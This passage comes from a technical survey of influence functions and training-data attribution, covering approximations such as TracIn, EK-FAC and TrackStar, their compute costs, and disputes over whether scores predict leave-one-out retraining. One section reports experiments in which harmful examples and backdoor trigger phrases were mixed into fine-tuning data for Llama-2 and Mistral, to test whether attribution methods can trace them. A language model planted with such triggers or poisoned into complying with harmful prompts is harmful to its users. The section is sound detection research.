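Freezing two-thirds of BERT's layers leaves about 28 million trainable parameters, so each gradient has fewer entries. The score is no less faithful to the resulting model, because fine-tuning could not change the frozen parameters. However, the explanations apply to a partly frozen model, which may have learned different things from one fine-tuned in full.

Another shortcut is to fine-tune the whole model and then compute scores from the last layer alone. For BERT with two labels, that layer has 1,538 parameters, so its Hessian is small enough to invert directly. This method treats the model as a logistic regression on 768 fixed features, so the scores omit how a training example changed those features during fine-tuning.

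In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) identify another problem with the last layer, which they call the cancellation effect. Nearly all training examples use the same last-layer weights, so their updates to those weights go in opposing directions and largely cancel. Each example can then have a large score even though the weights hardly changed.

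Yeh and colleagues measured the effect in a small network that sorts news articles by topic. Of its 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings, 102 were biases, constants that the network adds regardless of the input. The biases changed much less than the other weights during training (0.74 against 4.37), but their gradients, summed over all examples, were larger. The gradients of two different articles had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 in the last layer and 0.035 in the first, so last-layer scores distinguish less well between articles. Yeh and colleagues caution that the finding may not apply to models in which only the last layer is fine-tuned, or to models that generate text.

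### Dropping the Hessian

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix reduces the score to a dot product of two gradients, with no system of equations to solve. TracIn, a method that Garima Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives this dot product a meaning of its own. One training step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$, which lowers the test loss by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these reductions over checkpoints, copies of the model that the developer saved during training:

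$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_c \eta_c\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta_c) \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(\theta_c)$$

The sum estimates how much the steps on $z$ helped during the actual training run. That can differ greatly from the effect of removing $z$, since the model might have learned the same thing from other examples. The inverse Hessian discounts such redundancy. Without it, the positive review with "unfulfilling" in the invented set above would have only 1.5 times the influence of the positive review with "film", instead of about 100 times.

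Yeh and colleagues apply TracIn to the word embeddings instead of the last layer. BERT-Base has about 23 million embedding parameters, but a text produces gradients only for the words it contains. The score is therefore a sum over the words $w$ that the training example and the test input share:

$$I(z) = \sum_{w \,\in\, z \,\cap\, z_{\text{test}}} \nabla_{e(w)} \mathcal{L}(z) \cdot \nabla_{e(w)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$$

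The score depends on context as well as on which words the two texts share, because each word's gradient has passed back through all the layers above. Yeh and colleagues compared inference pairs that all contain "not". The word contributed 0.34 for two pairs with the hypotheses "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 when the second pair used "not only", where "not" does not negate anything. Two texts with no words in common can still get a score, because BERT adds the same markers at the start and end of every text, and the markers' gradients also reflect the context.

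The sum also shows which words of a training example matter. One training comment labelled non-toxic had a score of −9.2 for a toxic test comment, and the shared word "lazy" contributed −7.6 of it. The same training comment scored −3.45 for another toxic comment, almost all of it from "end". This partly combines influence scores with word highlighting, although the words explain the link between two texts and not the prediction alone. In deletion tests on three classification tasks, the embedding scores did better than last-layer scores, but they don't correct for curvature and they depend heavily on shared words.

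### Normalised influence

*RelatIF* derives normalised influence from a limit on how much an example may disturb the model as a whole. Giving example $z$, with gradient $g$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$ raises the average training loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 g^\top H^{-1} g$. If every example may raise that loss by the same small amount, an example with a large gradient gets less extra weight, and the ranking follows

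$$I_{\text{norm}}(z) = \frac{I(z)}{\sqrt{g^\top H^{-1} g}}$$

Normalising the scores can reverse the order of two training examples. Suppose the test gradient has length 1. A training example whose curvature-adjusted gradient has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the test gradient gets a plain score of 2 and a normalised score of 0.2. Another with length 1 and similarity 0.9 gets 0.9 on both.

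After normalisation, the score no longer estimates the effect of deleting a training example. An unusual example may have changed the prediction a lot and still fall in the ranking. Normalisation can also favour trivial texts. Sindlinger and colleagues found many fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." among the top examples for factual statements, which they attribute to normalisation giving too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

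### The score for a generated text

A generative language model produces a text one token (a word or word piece) at a time, so there is no single label to explain. Grosse and colleagues split the test input into a prompt and a completion and use the log-probability of the whole completion:

$$\log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t \log p(c_t \mid \text{prompt},\, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1})$$

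The test loss is the negative of this sum. The prompt's tokens provide context but do not count towards the test loss. All tokens of a training text count towards its loss, because the model learned to predict each of them. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", a positive score means the training text made those two words more probable after that prompt. On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means one more copy of the training text would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, making the completion about 2.7 times as probable.

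As with labels, explaining what a model wrote requires computing the score for the model's own completion, even if it is wrong. In tests of factual recall, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses the correct answer as the completion, so when the model gets a question wrong, the top examples support an answer it did not give. Sindlinger and colleagues also subtract the score for an incorrect sentence from the score for a correct one that differs only in the relevant detail. This removes the influence that the two sentences share, but it requires a suitable pair.

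A single score for a long answer combines the influence on all its claims. The score also depends on which model supplies the gradients. Many of the responses that Grosse and colleagues studied came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed the scores on smaller models that had only been pretrained, which is the initial training on large amounts of general text. Their scores therefore concern how the response became a possible continuation and do not explain why the assistant preferred it.

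### K-FAC and EK-FAC

LiSSA has to start again for every test input and may need thousands of iterations each time. Grosse and colleagues instead fit a compact approximation of the curvature once per model and reuse it. They used this on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The approximation, Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), uses the structure of a layer's gradient. If a layer multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, the gradient with respect to $W$ for one token is $\delta a^\top$, where $\delta$ is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Each entry of this matrix is the product of one output slope and one input. Written as one long vector, the gradient is $a \otimes \delta$, where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first vector or matrix by the whole of the second.

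K-FAC treats different layers as unrelated, so the curvature matrix splits into one block per layer. Each block of the Gauss–Newton matrix is an average over tokens, and K-FAC replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[a a^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\right] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\left[a a^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\delta^\top\right] = A \otimes S$$

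For these averages, the slopes come from tokens that the model samples from its own predictions, not from the tokens in the training text. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. If $V$ is the layer's part of the test gradient, arranged in the shape of $W$, then

$$(A \otimes S)^{-1}\,\text{vec}(V) = \text{vec}\left(S^{-1}\, V A^{-1}\right)$$

where vec stacks the columns of a matrix into one vector. A BERT layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights, so its block has 5.6 trillion entries. The factors $A$ and $S$ have about 10 million entries between them.

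The approximation is exact only if the squared inputs and squared slopes are uncorrelated. If a layer has one weight, and $a$ and $\delta$ are both 1 for half the tokens and both 3 for the rest, the true average of $a^2\delta^2$ is (1 + 81)/2 = 41. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$, which is 5, by the average of $\delta^2$, also 5, and gets 25.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, repairs part of this error. It keeps the principal directions of $A$ and $S$, their eigenvectors $Q_A$ and $Q_S$, but measures the average squared gradient along each combined direction afresh. In the one-weight example it would get 41. With these measurements in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, the damped inverse is

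$$(G_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1} v \;\approx\; (Q_A \otimes Q_S)\,(\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top v$$

The calculation rotates the test gradient into the principal directions, divides each component by its curvature plus the damping, and rotates the result back. Grosse and colleagues set the damping for each layer to a tenth of the average value in $\Lambda$, so that it scales with the layer's curvature. Han and colleagues used one constant throughout.

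EK-FAC approximated the same quantity about as accurately as LiSSA and was orders of magnitude faster over several test inputs. It needs a lot of memory. For a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, the stored matrices have 5.25 times as many entries as the layer has weights. Grosse and colleagues included only the transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and left out the attention layers. Their scores omit both interactions between layers and influence that passes through attention weights.

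Because the layers are separate, the total score is a sum of one score per layer. The gradient of a training text is also a sum over its tokens, so the score can be divided among tokens and shown as colours. These colours are easy to misread, because if "President George Washington" is influential because the model learned to predict "George", the colour falls on "President", the token before it. A token's gradient also contains information from the rest of the text, and Grosse and colleagues learned little from whether individual tokens had positive or negative values.

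### Too many training gradients

Even with a fast inverse, computing the score requires the gradient of every training example. Computing these gradients for all of a large language model's pretraining data would cost as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars. A simple implementation would repeat this computation for each test input.

They tried two ways around this problem. First, they used TF-IDF, a search technique that gives rare words more weight, to preselect the 10,000 training texts whose words overlapped most with the test input. This takes little compute, but it excludes any influential text that uses different words. Second, they processed many test inputs together, so that they could compute each training gradient once and compare it with all of them. To fit hundreds of test gradients in memory, they compressed each layer's curvature-adjusted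 gradient to a matrix of rank 32, which hardly changed the scores. They then scanned at least 10 million unfiltered training texts, a fraction of the data.

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, compresses the training gradients instead and stores them for all future test inputs. It turns the gradient of each text into a much shorter vector,

$$\phi(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

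and the influence score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the training text and the test input. The formula combines four operations:

- *Correction for each parameter.* $V$ holds the typical squared gradient of every parameter, which the training algorithm has already estimated. Dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating.
- *Random projection.* $P$ multiplies the gradient by random numbers and reduces it to 65,536 values. Dot products between vectors survive this approximately.
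- *Correction for curvature.* $R$ is built from the products of the compressed gradients and stands in for the Hessian. Each of the two vectors contributes $R^{-1/2}$, which together make $R^{-1}$.
- *Normalisation.* Cosine similarity removes the effect of gradient size, as in *RelatIF*.

A single random matrix for the projection would be unmanageably large, so TrackStar shrinks the rows and columns of gradient matrices separately. Reducing a 3,072 × 768 matrix to 192 × 48 this way takes about 630,000 random numbers instead of 22 billion.

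Chang and colleagues also depart from the usual definition of $R$. Their test prompts share templates such as "is located in the following country", and texts resembling the template filled the top of the lists. They therefore included gradients from the test prompts in $R$, giving them a weight of 90% or 99%, so that the correction suppresses what the prompts have in common. This makes the lists more specific, but the explanation of one answer then depends on which other prompts are in the test set.

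TrackStar has been used to search all 365 million texts, or 160 billion tokens, in the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model. At 65,536 numbers per text, a full index holds about 24 trillion numbers, which take up about 48 terabytes at two bytes each.

### Tools and costs in 2026

Open-source libraries now provide most of these methods. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library from the research group EleutherAI that includes K-FAC, EK-FAC and TrackStar, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents another for large language models. Bergson can store compressed gradients for later use, or compute training gradients as needed and keep only the scores. Storing gradients is worthwhile when there are many test inputs. Computing them as needed avoids compression and takes little disk space, but every new set of test inputs requires another pass through the training data.

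The choice of curvature approximation limits how large a model can be processed. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Quirke and colleagues could process a model with 72 billion parameters using gradient dot products, but only one with 14 billion using EK-FAC. They recommend methods that differentiate through the training run when enough computing power is available. These methods need intermediate checkpoints, and developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen have not released those from pretraining.

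Disk space is the other main constraint. LoGra (Sang Keun Choe and colleagues, 2024) stores compressed gradients much as TrackStar does, and reading them back takes most of the time for a new test input. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the files by storing each layer's compressed gradient as a product of two thin matrices. A 192 × 48 matrix has 9,216 entries, but its best approximation as one column times one row needs only 240 numbers. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature matrix. The space saved lets it project gradients onto more dimensions, which improved the scores more than storing each gradient precisely.

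Li and colleagues made the measurements in the table on one H200 GPU, or two for preparing Apertus-70B. For OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, they used training examples from fine-tuning, not pretraining, and truncated them to 1,024 and 512 tokens, respectively.

| Model and training examples | Method | Preparation | Stored gradients or statistics | Time per batch of test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 233,000 | EK-FAC | 7 hours | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours for 487 |
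| GPT-2 small, 233,000 | LoGra | 37 minutes | 575 GiB | 211 seconds for 487 |
| GPT-2 small, 233,000 | LoRIF | 6 hours | 511 GiB | 287 seconds for 487 |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million | LoGra | 68 hours | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds for 1,000 |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million | LoRIF, smallest files | 68 hours | 81 GiB | 36 seconds for 1,000 |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million | LoRIF, best scores | 72 hours | 647 GiB | 470 seconds for 1,000 |
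| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million | LoRIF, best scores | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds for 1,000 |

EK-FAC is slow here because it recomputes the training gradients for each batch, though its scores matched the results of retraining most closely on GPT-2 small. For the larger models, almost all the computation happens before the first explanation. Explaining even one answer from OLMo-3-7B requires nearly three days of preparation, after which each further answer adds almost no time.

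Research projects often reduce the amount of computation by sampling. Sindlinger and colleagues used Bergson to compare gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC on GPT-2-type models, with compressed gradients and a base sample of 5 million sentences. They left out EK-FAC's correction because it did not clearly improve the results. The project took 1,730 GPU-hours, including model training and failed runs.

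A faster alternative is to train a small model to predict the scores. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computes gradient similarities for a sample of texts and trains a compact text encoder to reproduce the ranking. To keep the gradients small, it takes them from LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a model for fine-tuning. The encoder then scores new examples from their text alone, 35 times faster than LoGra on a 4-billion-parameter model. In a search for toxic training examples among 10,000 texts, Influcoder took about 6 minutes, including training the encoder, while a method using adapter gradients directly took 80 minutes.

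The encoder is trained on scores that already leave out the Hessian, and it performs much worse on kinds of text absent from its training data. It also does not use the parameters of the model being explained, so if that model changes, the encoder's scores stay the same until someone computes new gradients and retrains it.

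## Does the score predict what happens when examples are removed?

The direct test of an influence score is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, retraining the model and measuring the change in the test loss. Researchers usually repeat this for many examples and report a correlation between the estimated and measured changes. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while Spearman's compares only the rankings. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Neither measures whether the estimates are the right size, since scores that are all ten times too small can still have a correlation of 1.

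### Small models

Scores best predict the effect of removing examples when the assumptions behind the formula hold. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, using a penalty on large weights. They picked a misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest positive or negative scores, then retrained the model without each of the 500 in turn. The estimated changes closely matched the measured ones.

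Koh and Liang then tested the formula where its assumptions fail. The loss of a support vector machine, another simple classifier, has a kink where the derivatives do not exist, and the plain formula greatly overestimated the effect of deleting examples. When they computed the scores on a smoothed version of the loss, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the measured effects.

Koh and Liang's hardest case was a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. It had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and its Hessian needed damping. Over the 100 most influential training images, the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removal was still 0.86. However, after each deletion Koh and Liang trained for 30,000 more steps from the existing parameters instead of starting afresh. This keeps the new model close to the old one and so favours a method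 based on small changes.

### Removing a tenth of BERT's training data

Han and colleagues ran a "sanity check" on BERT. For each test input, they removed 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples, retrained the model, and measured the change in its confidence in its original prediction. They repeated this with five random seeds, which fix the random choices in training. For the inference task, they merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "non-entailment".

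| Examples removed | Change in confidence, sentiment (points) | Change in confidence, inference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | −6.00 (± 1.12) | −11.62 (± 2.09) |
| Most opposing | +0.17 (± 0.50) | +2.01 (± 1.44) |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30 (± 0.54) | +1.01 (± 0.97) |
| Random | −1.67 (± 0.54) | +0.13 (± 1.07) |

Removing the strongest supporting examples clearly lowered confidence on both tasks. The evidence for the opposing examples is weaker, because on the inference task removing them raised confidence only one point more than removing examples with scores near zero, a difference within the margins of error.

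A test that removes 1,000 examples is much easier to pass than a test that removes one, because errors in the individual scores average out. Suppose the scores have a correlation of only 0.1 with the true effects of deletion, which makes them almost useless for picking out single examples, and the true effects are normally distributed around zero and add up. The 1,000 highest-scoring examples would have an average effect of only about 0.18 standard deviations, but their total effect would be nearly six times the standard deviation of the totals for random groups of 1,000. The scores would pass the test easily. But an explanation shows a reader only a handful of examples, and the test doesn't measure whether those few belong at the top.

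The labels may also explain part of the result. If most of the supporting examples carry the predicted label, removing 1,000 of them leaves fewer training examples with that label, which could lower confidence regardless of which ones were removed. Han and colleagues could have separated the two effects by also removing random examples with the same label, but they drew their random examples from the whole training set. Their results support the claim that a large group of high-scoring examples matters more than a random group, which is narrower than their conclusion that influence functions behave "reasonably and reliably" for BERT.

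### The fragility dispute

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether Koh and Liang's result for a small network held more widely. They started with Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers, and a network small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. Spearman's correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's single hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. LiSSA, a shortcut that avoids computing the exact Hessian, did only slightly worse, so most of the error came from the linear extrapolation.

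Basu and colleagues then tested larger image classifiers. The table gives Spearman's correlations for networks trained with weight decay on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The networks are listed roughly from smallest to deepest. "Hardest" is the test image with the highest loss, and "median" is one with a loss near the middle.

| Network | MNIST, hardest | MNIST, median | CIFAR-10, hardest | CIFAR-10, median |
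|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each correlation comes from one test image and the 40 training images with the highest influence. With so few training images, two unrelated rankings can easily have a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2 by chance, so the exact order of the networks means little. But the decline from the small network to ResNet50 is too large to attribute to chance. Removing weight decay lowered the correlation for the hardest CIFAR-10 image from 0.69 to 0.09 for LeNet but raised it from 0.42 to 0.69 for ResNet18.

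For the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and someone who receives a single influence list cannot tell how reliable it is. The scores were also much less accurate for training images lower in the ranking (around the 30th percentile of the scores) than for those at the top.

Basu and colleagues also tested ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images and a network of 25.5 million parameters. For two random test images, all correlations were below 0.15. This is weak evidence about the scores, because the measurements were unreliable. When they trained the original model a little longer without deleting anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million.

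Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, blame the testing procedure. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random starts and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. The steepest curvature of the loss did increase with network size, as Basu and colleagues had found, but accuracy did not fall correspondingly. The repetition makes this stronger evidence than the original experiment. It was not an exact replication, however, because they retrained only the last layer after each deletion and deleted the training examples with the highest loss rather than the highest influence.

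They also object to judging the estimates by Spearman's correlation. In one of their figures, an Iris model and an MNIST model both have a correlation of about 0.85, but the estimated effects follow the measured ones closely for Iris and deviate widely for MNIST. Continuing to train from the existing parameters also caused problems. After a deletion, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left the region where the linear approximation applies.

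These objections weaken the evidence for fragility, but they don't show that the scores are accurate. In Epifano and colleagues' own experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network and fell sharply for larger ones. They conclude that nobody has a sound enough test to call the explanations unfaithful, but without such a test, nobody can call them faithful either.

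### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer a different explanation for the poor correlations. They argue that an influence function in a deep network is a good approximation, but not of leave-one-out retraining. It approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the deletion of an example $z$ from a model with trained parameters $\hat\theta$, the PBRF gives the parameters

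$$\theta_{-z} = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta, \hat\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{L}(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2\right]$$

The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$, so it pushes the model to fit that example less well. The other two terms keep the model from changing much, and the last one is the damping penalty.

$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ has moved. If $o$ is the new output, $\hat o$ the original output and $\ell_i$ the loss as a function of the output, then

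$$D_i = \ell_i(o) - \ell_i(\hat o) - \nabla \ell_i(\hat o)\cdot(o - \hat o)$$

For a classifier, this amounts to replacing the true labels with the model's predicted probabilities. Suppose the trained model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8. Increasing this to 0.9 would reduce the ordinary training loss from 0.22 to 0.11. The Bregman term is zero at 0.8 and rises to 0.04 at 0.9, so it penalises the change even though the prediction improves.

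In the earlier example of averaging 1, 2 and 6, deleting 6 and refitting moves the mean from 3 to 1.5. With a damping of 1, equal to the curvature, the PBRF moves it only to 2.4, and the influence function's estimate is 2.5. The estimate is close to the PBRF but far from the result of refitting. Without damping, the PBRF for this model would also be 1.5.

Bae and colleagues split the difference between an influence estimate and full retraining into five parts:

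- *Warm-start gap*: retraining from the original starting point can reach a different solution from continued training that begins at the trained parameters.
- *Proximity gap*: real retraining has no damping to restrain it.
- *Non-convergence gap*: if training stopped early, continuing it changes the model even when nobody deletes anything.
- *Linearisation error*: the influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line.
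- *Solver error*: LiSSA and similar methods only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

They call the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence parts "gaps" because these reflect a different question, and use "error" only for mistakes in the calculation. To measure the parts, they took a range of models, deleted 20 random training examples one at a time for each, and compared the models' outputs. In logistic regression all five parts were small. In the neural networks the gaps accounted for most of the difference, and in most of these networks the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. The only language model was a two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The non-convergence gap was the largest of the five parts for that model.

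On MNIST, Spearman's correlations between the influence estimates and the three possible targets were as follows.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates are almost unrelated to the results of retraining from scratch. This test is harder than Koh and Liang's because Bae and colleagues deleted random examples instead of the most influential ones. For some of these networks, continued training and retraining from scratch gave quite different correlations, although Basu and colleagues had reported that continued training was a good substitute.

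A training example's score for a deep network estimates how the prediction would move if someone adjusted the finished model to fit that example less well, while keeping its other outputs and its parameters nearly unchanged. It is therefore a poor guide to what a new model trained without the example would have predicted. A high score can defensibly be read as showing that the finished model's answer is sensitive to the example, but not that the model would have answered differently without it.

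The close match with the PBRF is also partly built in, because Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF from the assumptions of a damped influence function. The match shows that the calculation is sound, but not that its result is worth knowing. Bae and colleagues argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't depend on exact agreement with retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from this work that researchers should state which quantity they want before they judge an approximation to it. Which quantity they choose matters a great deal when they use it to explain a prediction.

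### Failures in fine-tuned language models

Retraining a large language model once for each deleted example usually takes too much compute. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead used data for which they thought they knew the right answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models of about 7 billion parameters with LoRA adapters, then computed scores with LiSSA, plain gradient dot products and DataInf, an approximation designed for such adapters.

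In one experiment, examples of harmful answers were mixed into harmless fine-tuning data. Llama-2 complied with about 90% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, but with fewer than 1% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone. The harmful examples were clearly responsible as a group, but influence methods usually failed to rank one first for harmful answers when only 8% of the data was harmful. With that mixture, LiSSA ranked a harmful example first for 0.3% of the test inputs and DataInf for 7.3%, compared with about 8% for choosing at random. When half the data was harmful, LiSSA did so for 95%. On Mistral, the figures for the 8% mixture were 21% for LiSSA and 10% for DataInf.

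The pattern was similar for backdoors, trigger phrases that make a model misbehave. With one trigger in the training data, the influence methods ranked an example containing it first for 72% to 82% of the test inputs, but with five different triggers this fell to between 16% and 43%. In a task with five categories of emotion, the top example belonged to the right category for 27% to 44% of the test inputs, compared with about 20% by chance. On arithmetic problems, however, all the methods scored at least 94%. Searching for the training examples with internal representations most similar to the test input's did better in nearly all these comparisons.

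None of these tests used leave-one-out retraining, so an example from another category could have had more effect on a prediction than any from the same category, and a single harmful example might matter little while 19 others remain. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models only on the examples that each method selected. On the emotion task and a grammar task, models trained on examples chosen by influence were less accurate than those trained on examples chosen by similarity. The harmful-data result is the hardest to dismiss, because the model's behaviour there depended on the examples that the influence methods missed.

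Approximation error is one of three reasons Li and colleagues give for the failures. With LoRA, they argue, the Hessian has curvature in few directions, so after damping its inverse is close to $1/\lambda$ times the identity matrix and barely affects the ranking. LiSSA and plain gradient products give similar results, which fits this account. But the argument also requires the curvature to be small compared with the damping. A direction whose curvature is nine times the damping gets only a tenth of the weight of a flat direction, and training gradients may lie mostly in the curved directions.

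Their second reason is uncertain convergence. They computed scores at successive checkpoints of fine-tuning and found that the influence methods had low, unstable accuracy, even as the loss settled. Similarity of representations worked well throughout.

The third reason, which Li and colleagues regard as the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved Llama-2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful prompts. This is weaker evidence against influence functions than it looks, because an influence score depends on the direction of the parameter shift as well as its length. Two shifts of equal length can therefore have very different scores.

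### Randomness between training runs

Retraining on identical data can give a different model, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence scores also vary with the order of the data. It proposes measuring an example's influence by how easily one can distinguish the results of many training runs with the example from the results of many runs without it.

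Variation between training runs makes the effect of one example very hard to measure. Suppose that deleting the example raises the test loss by 0.001 on average, and that the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. A researcher would need about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. If deleting a group of examples raised the loss by 0.1, two runs with the group and two without it would be enough. Testing single examples is more relevant to an explanation than testing groups, but it is often impractical.

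In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) conclude that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". A score may correlate poorly with the results from one retrained model because of chance differences between training runs, rather than because the score is bad. They think an attribution method should predict how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training could produce. The average alone can miss such a change. In one small regression task, deleting a certain point hardly moved the mean prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run.

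The linear datamodelling score (LDS), now a common test, averages out some of this noise by retraining the model on many random subsets of the data, usually several times each. The method under test predicts the outcome for each subset by adding up its scores for the individual examples, and the LDS is Spearman's correlation between these predictions and the average measured outcomes. This is stricter than Han and colleagues' test because the method has to rank random groups against one another instead of finding one extreme group. It still does not check the top few examples individually.

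### Better Hessians

A more exact Hessian might not help if influence functions rest on doubtful assumptions. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough for exact calculations and trained on 1,617 images of digits. For each setting, they trained 5,000 models, 50 on each of 100 random subsets containing half the data.

More exact curvature gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by a version that ignores interactions between layers, then EK-FAC and finally K-FAC. The differences shrank as training approached convergence. Extra layers lowered the LDS for every method. Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC usually added the most error to the curvature, but the step that added the most error did not always lower the LDS the most. When the model had trained for only 10 passes through the data, switching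 from the Hessian to the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for 3.5% of the approximation error but about 72% of the total drop in LDS.

Hong and colleagues caution that the order may differ for transformers, which they did not test. Li and colleagues found little difference between scores with and without a Hessian in their language models, and Sindlinger and colleagues also see reasons to think that leaving out the curvature is less harmful than it sounds. Damping may explain the disagreement, since a heavily damped Hessian has little effect on the scores. Hong and colleagues used no damping and instead discarded directions with almost no curvature.

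### Differentiating through training

Unrolled differentiation avoids the assumption that training reached a minimum. It follows the actual training run and calculates how a small change in an example's weight would have altered each step. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after step $t$ change as the weight of $z$ decreases. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$,

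$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta_t)$$

The first term carries forward the example's earlier effects, which shrink fastest in directions of high curvature. The second is the example's direct effect at that step. If the parameters settle, $r$ stops changing when $Hr = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$, which is the influence function's formula. The recursion is nearly the same as LiSSA's.

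Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this result for training on random batches, without assuming a convex loss, if the learning rate decays suitably and the run converges to a local minimum. In directions where the loss has no curvature, the response depends on the path training took, and the influence function omits that part. On the small task of predicting the strength of concrete, the omitted part was negligible, and the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 0.9 late in training. The proof better justifies using influence functions in deep learning, but it does not cover models whose training stops early, as BERT's fine-tuning often does.

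Unrolling a long training run exactly takes a lot of compute. SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and others proposed in 2024, divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints. It can also account for training that never converged.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the exact derivative through the whole training run. They also fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so retraining on a given dataset always produces the same model. The scores therefore concern how this particular model would have turned out with different data, rather than how such models turn out on average. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that people often want to know about a particular model. This is usually true of someone asking about a single prediction.

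In their tests, they removed random 1% subsets of the training data. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured test losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than random guessing. The predicted losses were also the right size, which a correlation alone would not show. These predictions come much closer than the scores discussed so far to showing what would have happened without a given example, although the tests removed groups of examples rather than single ones.

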